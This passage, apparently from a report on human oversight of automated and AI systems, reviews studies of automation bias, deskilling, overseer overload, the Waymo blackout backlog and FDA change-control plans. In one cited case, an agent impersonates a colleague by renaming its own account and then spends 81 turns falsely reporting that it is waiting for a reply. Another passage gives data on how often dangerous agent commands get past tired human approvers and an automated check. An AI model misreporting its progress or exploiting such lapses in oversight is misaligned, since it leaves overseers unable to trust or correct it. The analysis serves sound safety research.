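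People may also stop searching too soon. Someone who has read 99 log files without finding a fault has little reason to read the hundredth to the end, where there may be one. Making the evidence clearer will not help if the person never reaches it.

An aid that works well leaves people with few events to spot themselves. In Skitka's experiment, people without the aid had to spot all 100 events, so checking the gauges was frequently useful. People with the aid needed to spot only the six it failed to announce. This may explain much of the gap between the groups. Laboratory detection rates are also likely to overstate how well overseers detect faults in practice if the experimenters used far more faults than a real system would produce.

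### More automation, worse recovery

After catching a failure, a person may still have to take over the work. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that had compared different amounts of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much the automation did, and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched people's results. Tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

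More automation went with better performance in normal operation (0.51) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People working with more automation also understood the situation less well (−0.29).

The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action. In the web shop, a display reading "add a server" would therefore be riskier than one reading "the servers are overloaded". Self-adaptive systems usually carry out the whole MAPE-K loop, including planning and execution, so their overseers tend to face the greater risk from the start.

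Results varied between experiments, and some showed no penalty for more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. The pooled result is a good reason to test whether people can take over a particular system, but it should not be relied on to estimate how well they will do it.

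### Physicians and an AI that got worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to de Lemos's case of an operator who does not know that the system has changed. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were in their early years of supervised practice, and 11 were more experienced.

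Editing the AI's recommendations gave the researchers exact control over its accuracy. The AI was right on nine of the ten recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal. In the last block, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests, but not that it would get worse.

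Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before listening. The rest listened first and gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. Psychologists call this safeguard "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think before they see the AI's answer. The first answers also let the researchers measure how well these participants did unaided.

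Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the first block they were less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 90%. In the other blocks they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than participants answering unaided.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to define success: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The first definition fits a decision about whether to add an overseer to a working system. By that standard, the participants reduced accuracy by 8.5 percentage points when the AI was working well and raised it by 58.3 points when it had failed completely. If all errors are equally harmful and the AI is always in one of these two states, overseers like these are worth having once it spends more than about 13% of its cases in the failed state:

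8.55 / (8.55 + 58.33) ≈ 0.13.

Few hospitals would knowingly keep using an AI that failed that often. But a missed heart condition can do far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test, and a hospital that gave more weight to missed conditions would get a different threshold.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the participants' accuracy also shows how often they rejected bad advice. They rejected 58% of it and followed 42%. Older results are similar. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

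After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. So people corrected many individual recommendations without concluding that the system had changed. An overseer who does this will keep treating each new recommendation as if it came from the original system.

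### Why forming a view first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants to resist bad advice better if they answered before seeing the recommendation. Overall they did not, and in the last block they did worse, with an accuracy of 52.1% compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first.

These participants often abandoned correct answers. Their unaided accuracy stayed roughly constant, but their confidence in their unaided answers had dropped measurably by the third block, while their trust in the AI did not drop measurably until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

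A calculation shows why giving way could seem sensible. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, since there are only two possible answers. The odds that it is the AI are

(0.96 × 0.20) : (0.04 × 0.80) = 6 : 1.

On these figures, the physician should defer to the AI. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the odds become 4 to 1 in the physician's favour. Committing to an answer first gives physicians an independent opinion, but not the information they need to decide whether to trust it over the AI's.

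The pattern of disagreements contained that information. On the same assumptions, the physician should disagree with the AI on about two in ten recordings when it is 96% accurate, five when it is 50% accurate, and eight when it is always wrong. A running count would have revealed the decline, but people concentrating on one heart sound at a time are unlikely to keep one. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such shifts because they can monitor many cases at once.

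The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of oversight. The AI's accuracy fell in the same order for every participant, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused people as well as warning them. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, but they also faced none of the interruptions and time pressure of a hospital. With only 24 people in each group, the advantage of seeing the recommendation first could easily be smaller than it looks (p = 0.037 for the change in the gap between the groups across blocks).

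### Programmers who checked the wrong thing

Unlike the physicians in that experiment, who judged one recording at a time, people overseeing an AI agent have to decide what to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well they do this. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but contained a "silent" defect. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

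Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts, or 39%. They usually didn't realize when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants checked the code beyond the compulsory test, but often with the wrong kind of check. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. Only 35 of the 71 attempts included a test that could expose the defect in the code, and in five of those the participant saw the revealing result but did not understand it.

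More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. After the researchers showed participants their results from the first half, the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second. Participants aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may account for some of this improvement.

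Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the pattern is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that people check as much as seems necessary given their recent experience.

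The participants clearly helped, since the agent alone would have delivered 71 faulty programs. But four of the six tasks involved faulty code, and anyone relying on such an agent at work would encounter faults less often and probably check less carefully. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% average is a poor guide to the rate for any particular kind of defect.

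### Overriding advice that was right

Researchers have studied needless overrides less than missed failures, but the physicians' first block allows an estimate. The AI was right on nine recordings out of ten. If f is the share of its correct recommendations that participants rejected and h is the share of wrong ones they rejected, their accuracy was

0.9(1 − f) + 0.1h = 0.8145.

Since h must be between 0 and 1, f must be between about 9% and 21%. Participants therefore rejected at least one in 11 correct recommendations from a system they had just heard was 96% accurate. The same participants later followed 42% of wrong recommendations. Trusting the AI less would have worsened their results at the beginning and improved them at the end.

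*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, attributes such overrides partly to physicians' attachment to their first impressions. On this account, clinical experience can make them more resistant to machine advice that contradicts their intuition, whether or not the advice is right.

People also commonly ignore automation because of false alarms, which are hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of faultless actions. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, about 10 in 11 alarms will be false. An operator who learns to dismiss alarms will be right most of the time, but will probably dismiss the real ones too.

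Many people do better with an aid than without one, despite some automation bias. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or less than 2% of all cases, to automation bias. This is a strong argument for giving clinicians the AI, but showing that clinicians improve on the AI would also require knowing the AI's accuracy without them.

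### When two judges are better than one

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, examined comparisons of this kind. Schlicker and colleagues cite it as a parallel for their findings that adding people can make a highly reliable AI less accurate, and that an unreliable AI can make people perform worse than they would alone.

For a choice between two answers, it is possible to work out what a successful combination requires. Let a be the person's accuracy and m the machine's, with unrelated errors. If both are right, the joint answer is right, assuming the person never abandons an answer they agree on. If they disagree, the result depends on s, the share of disagreements that the person settles correctly. Their joint accuracy is

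am + s[a(1 − m) + m(1 − a)].

If a person is right 80% of the time, a machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, their combined accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26s, where s is the share of disagreements the person settles correctly. The person improves on the machine only if s is above 69%, which is the share they would get by always siding with the machine. Being good at the task is therefore not enough, because the person also has to recognise at least some of the cases in which the machine is wrong.

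If the machine's accuracy drops to 60%, joint accuracy becomes 0.48 + 0.44s, where s is the share of disagreements the person settles correctly. The person then does better with the machine than alone only if s is above 73%, which is what they would get by always ignoring the machine. A person who doesn't notice the drop and keeps siding with the machine, as was best before, settles only 27% of disagreements correctly and ends up with the machine's 60% accuracy.

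People can do better than either fixed habit if they have information that the machine lacks, or if they can tell which kinds of case it handles poorly. The Qantas crew had such information because they knew about the fuel leak, but the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had little beyond the recordings that the AI also had.

### From fixed systems to changing ones

None of these experiments used a system that reorganised itself. Parasuraman and colleagues varied how often their routine worked, and Schlicker and colleagues made their AI deteriorate, but the task and the meaning of the display stayed the same until the mismatched pictures at the end.

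People in the flight simulator noticed more failures when reliability varied, but most of the physicians did not notice that the AI's reliability had collapsed. The pattern of change may explain this difference. In the simulator, reliability went up and down every ten minutes, so people regularly met periods of frequent failure. The AI declined only once, after a good start and a reassuring accuracy figure. A system that reconfigures itself once a month is more like the AI, so there is little reason to expect its changes to keep overseers alert.

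The experiments probably make oversight look easier than it would be with a changing system. Participants could compare the system's output with a fixed standard. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and Dissanayake's programmers had a written list of requirements. When an AI agent revises its plan, the overseer may have to work out which plan the output should match.

Errors in such agents can also occur long before they become visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and in the largest group of runs, the median gap before it became visible was about two-thirds of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it.

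In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question through a company's chat system. Instead of finding the colleague, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An overseer who checked only during the wait would have seen nothing wrong, because the mistake was visible only in the earlier steps.

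Wang and colleagues estimated that human review could have caught the error in 31 of the 95 runs, and that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in 70. They did not test either estimate. No people took part in the runs, and a language model did the analysis without humans checking a sample.

The experiments provide even less evidence about needless interventions in a changing system. Unfamiliar behaviour is often a sign of a fault in a fixed system, but in a self-reconfiguring one it may be a correct response to new conditions. An overseer who learned the old configuration has reason to be suspicious whether the behaviour is faulty or correct. Measuring how often such an overseer would step in needlessly would require an experiment with changes that look wrong but are right. None of these experiments included such changes, so the 5% and 10%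 used for the web shop's operator have no experimental counterpart.

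## What volume, fatigue and lost practice do to oversight

Laboratory experiments rarely last more than a few hours, but an overseer may do the same job for years. Oversight that works at first can fail later because operators lose their skills, receive more requests than they can answer, or stop reading what they approve.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of lost skill and deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers, she argues, automate what they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them, and automation removes that practice. When the automation fails, the plant is probably behaving unusually, so operators need more skill than before even though they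 are out of practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely fail and so give operators the least practice.

Manual skills fade without practice, particularly the finer points, such as how strongly to correct an error and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After only watching for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy corrections.

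Operators also forget what they know about the plant if they rarely use that knowledge. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of supervisors would never acquire the same knowledge.

Psychologists call the overall effect the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have been watching automation do worse when they take over than if they had been in control all along. Part of the problem arises within a single shift. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over in seconds has no time for this, and training can't provide that knowledge of the plant's current state, though it can restore skill.

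Bainbridge gives no measurements of how quickly skills fade. Her argument also applies only where somebody has to take over. She recommends shutting a process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known measurement of declining skill among people who work with AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, all experienced in examining the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. A clinical trial required the system to be on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI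 was introduced.

Before the doctors had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI switched on, they found one in 25.3% of examinations, so it did not clearly improve on their earlier unaided results.

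The study was not a randomised comparison of the two periods. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Workload is an obvious alternative explanation, because busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even without AI. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list.

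The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them examined by the five women. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that centres with unusually high rates at the start may have drifted back towards the average.

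Lost practice is a slightly odd explanation, because these doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off, which would be more a change of habit than a loss of ability.

Later studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from 2025, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found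 no decline in unaided detection. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve naturally over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. Even a temporary effect would matter for an overseer, who has to take over from automation that was running moments earlier. The Polish conditions are therefore more relevant to oversight, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

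### Practising on a system that no longer exists

Operators of a self-reconfiguring system may practise diligently and become expert in a configuration the system no longer uses. Doctors who examine the bowel don't have this problem, because the bowel stays the same from year to year and continued practice keeps their skill useful.

According to the delay equation, well-practised corrections that work with 5-minute-old data can make the swings grow if a reconfiguration makes the data 10 minutes old. Bainbridge says the strength and timing of corrections are the parts of the skill that fade most. A reconfiguration can make both wrong even if the skill has not faded.

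A simulator has the same weakness if its makers update it only occasionally. Suppose that important changes to the real system come at random, at an average rate of r per month, that the system never returns to an old configuration, and that engineers update the simulator every T months. The share of the time for which the simulator matches the system is

(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

If a system undergoes one important change every three months on average and its simulator is updated every six months, the simulator is accurate 43% of the time. Monthly updates raise this to 85%. An AI agent that writes its own tools may change far more often, and each copy would need its own simulator.

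### Why delays rise sharply

Skilled, attentive operators can still fail if too many requests reach them. Suppose a team can handle μ requests an hour and receives λ. If a request takes W hours on average from arrival to answer, about λW requests are in the system at any time. A new request must wait for the team to deal with those and then with the request itself, at 1/μ hours each:

W = (λW + 1) / μ, so W = 1 / (μ − λ).

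This assumes that requests arrive at random, that handling times vary randomly, and that the team takes requests one at a time. The average time from a request's arrival to its completion then depends only on the spare capacity, μ − λ. For a team that can handle 100 requests an hour, that time is 3 minutes when it receives 80 an hour, 6 minutes at 90, 12 minutes at 95 and an hour at 99. The work on each request takes an average of only 36 seconds, and the rest is waiting.

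The team can handle 100 requests an hour, so the queue grows whenever more arrive. After three hours at 200 an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait about three hours. If demand then returns to 80 an hour, the team reduces the backlog by only 20 an hour and needs 15 hours to clear it.

K, the standing cost of having an operator, can therefore change greatly even if the operator doesn't. Suppose the web shop loses 0.03 orders for each minute a change waits for approval. At 80 requests an hour, K is 0.09 and the original operator's net benefit is +0.015 orders per change. At 95 requests an hour, an increase of 19%, K is 0.36 and the net benefit falls to −0.255, so the operator does more harm than good.

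The team could keep the delay at 3 minutes by spending about 31 seconds on each request instead of 36. A manager who tracks only delays would then see no problem, although the operators would have less time to notice anything wrong.

### Waymo's backlog in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car asks remote staff to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo told the California regulator in a filing that the cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly.

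That day, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some late replies added to the congestion. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. San Francisco's emergency agencies told the regulator of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

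A fleet is especially prone to such surges because one event can leave every car needing help at once. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every eight hours on average, for a total of 100 requests an hour. If a blackout raises the rate to once an hour per car, the team receives 800 requests an hour, which would overwhelm even twice the usual staff. The queue levels off only once much of the fleet is stopped in the road, because waiting cars send no new requests.

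Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune, called this an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that prioritizing requests poorly could make delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. Some cars were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival might clear a car to move while another car still blocked it.

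Emergency staff who could have helped to clear the streets also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

How much safety the confirmations added depends on how often staff told a car not to cross when crossing would have caused a collision. Waymo gives no figure. It says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early on and is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. This suggests that the company considers many of the confirmations unnecessary, though it also has a commercial reason to want fewer of them.

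On an ordinary evening, a reply within seconds barely delays a car, so the checks would be worthwhile even if they very rarely prevented a collision. During the blackout on 20 December, the same checks left cars blocking streets and fire engines. The checks may well have made the cars safer on most days but less safe on that one.

### Approving without reading

Unlike the Waymo staff, who had too many requests to answer in time, people who supervise AI agents often answer in time but stop reading the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this "approval fatigue" and argues more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to judge whether each step is safe while trying to finish a task. The agent produces plans, explanations and tool calls faster than anyone can review them, and frequent requests for approval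 encourage quick, habitual answers.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train the agent on them, tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim. The agent will then produce more of these, making careful review harder still.

The feedback loop is a prediction from a position paper, which reports no measurements of its own. The paper draws on older research on automation, accounts by programmers, and studies of people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays. Much of this evidence concerns people who hand their work to AI, so it can't show that supervising AI wears people down.

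Developers have more direct data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Anthropic published the figure to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. By itself, the figure is weak evidence that users review carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

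Anthropic commissioned a more informative test. In each of 1,053 sessions, a paid tester received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users.

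Tiredness may not be the only cause of the decline. The prevalence effect would also make people less careful after a long run of harmless requests, and a break would relieve only the tiredness. The people who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

These figures allow a rough estimate of whether such approvals do any good. Users reject 3% of real requests, so if almost all of those requests are harmless, f is about 3%. That makes h / f about 4.5 for early and late requests combined, and about 1.7 after 50 requests. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, refusals do more good than harm only if stopping that command prevents about 220 times as much harm as a needless refusal causes, or about 600 times as much late in a session. Saving a company's database could easily meet that standard, since a needless refusal may take only a minute to fix.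 Even careless approval may therefore be better than no check, unless the delay to the other 999 commands outweighs the benefit.

Human approval looks much weaker than the automated check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in this test, so the check's net benefit is unknown. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

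Frequent requests also lead people to turn off oversight. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

### Fewer requests, breaks and rotation

Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones. But users may reject a plan just because they want something different, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together.

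Fewer requests also mean shorter queues. Cutting requests from 95 an hour to 80 reduces the average delay from 12 minutes to 3. The gain is smaller if only the difficult requests remain. If 50 arrive each hour and each takes a full minute, the team can handle 60 an hour and the average delay is 6 minutes. If the filter removes only harmless requests, dangerous ones make up a larger share of the rest, which should make people more likely to notice them.

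Mitchell and colleagues also suggest compulsory breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted work, but they did not test these remedies. The Polish doctors already alternated between days with AI and days without it, and their unaided detection rate still fell, although workload may have caused the drop.

Rotating operators can make it harder for them to know what the system is doing. Bainbridge, citing earlier research, writes that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. But an operator may need 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, so someone who rotates every half hour could spend most of each turn catching up. Overlapping shifts avoid this if the next operator watches for a while before taking over, but two people must then be paid for part of the time.

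### Simulators and manual control

Bainbridge recommends letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, where this is impossible, giving them simulator practice. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She therefore advises training operators in general problem-solving strategies, and notes the irony of teaching them to follow instructions and then relying on them for intelligence.

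Operators of a self-reconfiguring system should also practice in several configurations, including some they have to identify before acting. Actions that work in almost any configuration, such as disconnecting Knight Capital's router from the market, deserve the most practice because they stay useful after the system changes.

An experiment supports brief returns to manual control. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used much the same flight-simulator task as the 1993 complacency experiment, with automated engine monitoring over three half-hour sessions. All groups caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. After the automation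 resumed, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than before.

The second method is attractive because people who are monitoring well can keep the automation. But the experiment ended within 40 minutes of automated running after the manual period, so it is evidence about attention during a shift, not about whether ten minutes of practice preserves a skill for months. The engine task also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether an operator of a changing system would need a manual period after each major reconfiguration.

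Handing tasks back and forth also gives people another change to keep track of. Morrison (1993) warns in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of US Navy research on cockpits that shift tasks between pilot and computer, that such automation creates new problems between people and machines even as it solves old ones. A pilot who is unsure whose turn it is to watch the engines may leave them unwatched. Manual control also has to be possible. An operator could manually control the number of servers for a small web shop for ten minutes, but not for a cloud platform that makes thousands of changes in that time.

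## Deciding what people approve, when they may intervene and who has the last word

Nobody can approve thousands of changes in ten minutes, so designers have to decide beforehand which changes need a person's approval, how long people get to respond, and whose decision stands if a person and the software disagree.

### Sorting changes by the harm they could do

Many changes to a running system could not hurt anyone. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) separates these from the rest by sorting adaptations into four types. The last column of the table follows naturally from this scheme but is not part of it.

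| Type | Effect on safety | Evidence that the change is safe | What people can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, if the change works as intended | Not needed for each change | Nothing further |
| I | Real, but every option on a fixed list is safe in all conditions | Complete before launch | The list, once |
| II | Real, and each option on a fixed list is safe only in certain conditions | Complete before launch, except for a check of the conditions | The list and the conditions |
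| III | Real, with no fixed list or no way to show beforehand that the options are safe | Available only while the system runs | Limits and a fallback beforehand, and major changes as they arise |

One of their examples is a water heater that chooses among preset controller settings. These changes are Type II because a setting's safety depends on conditions such as the flow of water into the heater. An AI agent that writes its own tools makes Type III changes if those tools can affect anyone's safety.

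Diemert and Weber extend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, to find out how a change could do harm. Older methods mostly deal with parts that break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works but one gives another the wrong instruction. Analysts list the hazards and draw a diagram of what controls what. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

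One hazard they analysed concerns DeltaIoT, a network of wireless sensors that reports incidents to a building's security staff. The hazard is a missing report, and the relevant command is the planner's instruction to rearrange the network. If interference blocks some sensors' messages, the planner searches for a better arrangement. But if its goals conflict (perhaps saving battery power and losing few messages) and no arrangement satisfies them all, it produces no plan. The network then stays as it is, and the security staff never hear about a break-in.

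Nothing in this scenario has broken and the system has not changed, so an overseer whose job was to approve changes would have had nothing to approve. A designer could deal with the hazard by ranking the goals beforehand or by having the planner raise an alarm whenever it finds no solution. Diemert and Weber found 33 such scenarios for the sensor network and 12 for the water heater.

Analysts can ask the same questions about the operator's commands. For a button that cancels a change, they would consider what happens if the operator presses it when the change was needed, or while the change is half finished. With little effort, they can learn which needless interventions would be dangerous before anyone makes one.

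The sorting assumes that changes work as intended, but even a Type 0 change can do harm if it doesn't. For example, a monitoring program might send so many requests that a safety controller runs short of processing time. Diemert and Weber tested the method only by applying it themselves, and did not check whether other analysts would find the same hazards. The sorting is therefore a good way to decide where people should focus, but weak evidence that the other changes are harmless.

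### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medicine has the most developed system for approving changes before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A device that learns from new data does not fit this approach, so its manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

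A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each intended change and how the device must perform afterwards. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and what test results the model must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

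In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original. A retrained version that passes the agreed tests can go straight into use. But if it can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise this improvement without a new application, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

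A planned change also falls outside the approval if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in its protocol. The company probably needs to submit a new application even if the new standard is just as good.

The alarm's margin is measured from the original device, which stops small losses from adding up beyond the limit. Suppose the software detects 95% of emergencies and an update may cut that by up to 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version with the previous one, five updates could lower detection to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original keeps detection at 93% or above. Small losses can add up in the same way in any system that changes in small steps,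 including an AI agent whose daily edits to its own instructions all look minor.

Combinations of changes are harder to control than single changes, because a plan with five changes that a manufacturer can adopt in any combination allows 2⁵ = 32 versions of the device, and a plan with ten allows 1,024. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

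The FDA will also consider plans under which software updates itself without human review. In a webinar on FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff suggested that manufacturers set clear "boundaries or guardrails" for such updates. Cloud engineers can set similar limits by allowing an autoscaler to run between 20 and 200 servers and shut down no more than a tenth of them in five minutes.

Approving changes in advance has clear advantages over approving them during operation, because reviewers have months instead of seconds and no patient has to wait for their decision. In the operator calculation, K is close to zero for every change inside the plan.

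The main disadvantage is that people can approve only what they can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which analyses an EU proposal for similar plans, points out that developers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate its changes when they apply. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one of the American plans. The researchers could not identify what was holding manufacturers back.

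At least one company has used such a plan for a real update, to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, in tests on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in particular groups of patients.

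The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception. Providers need a new assessment when they substantially modify a high-risk system, unless they defined the change in their first assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, so a vague one could permit almost any change.

### Endorsing changes as they happen

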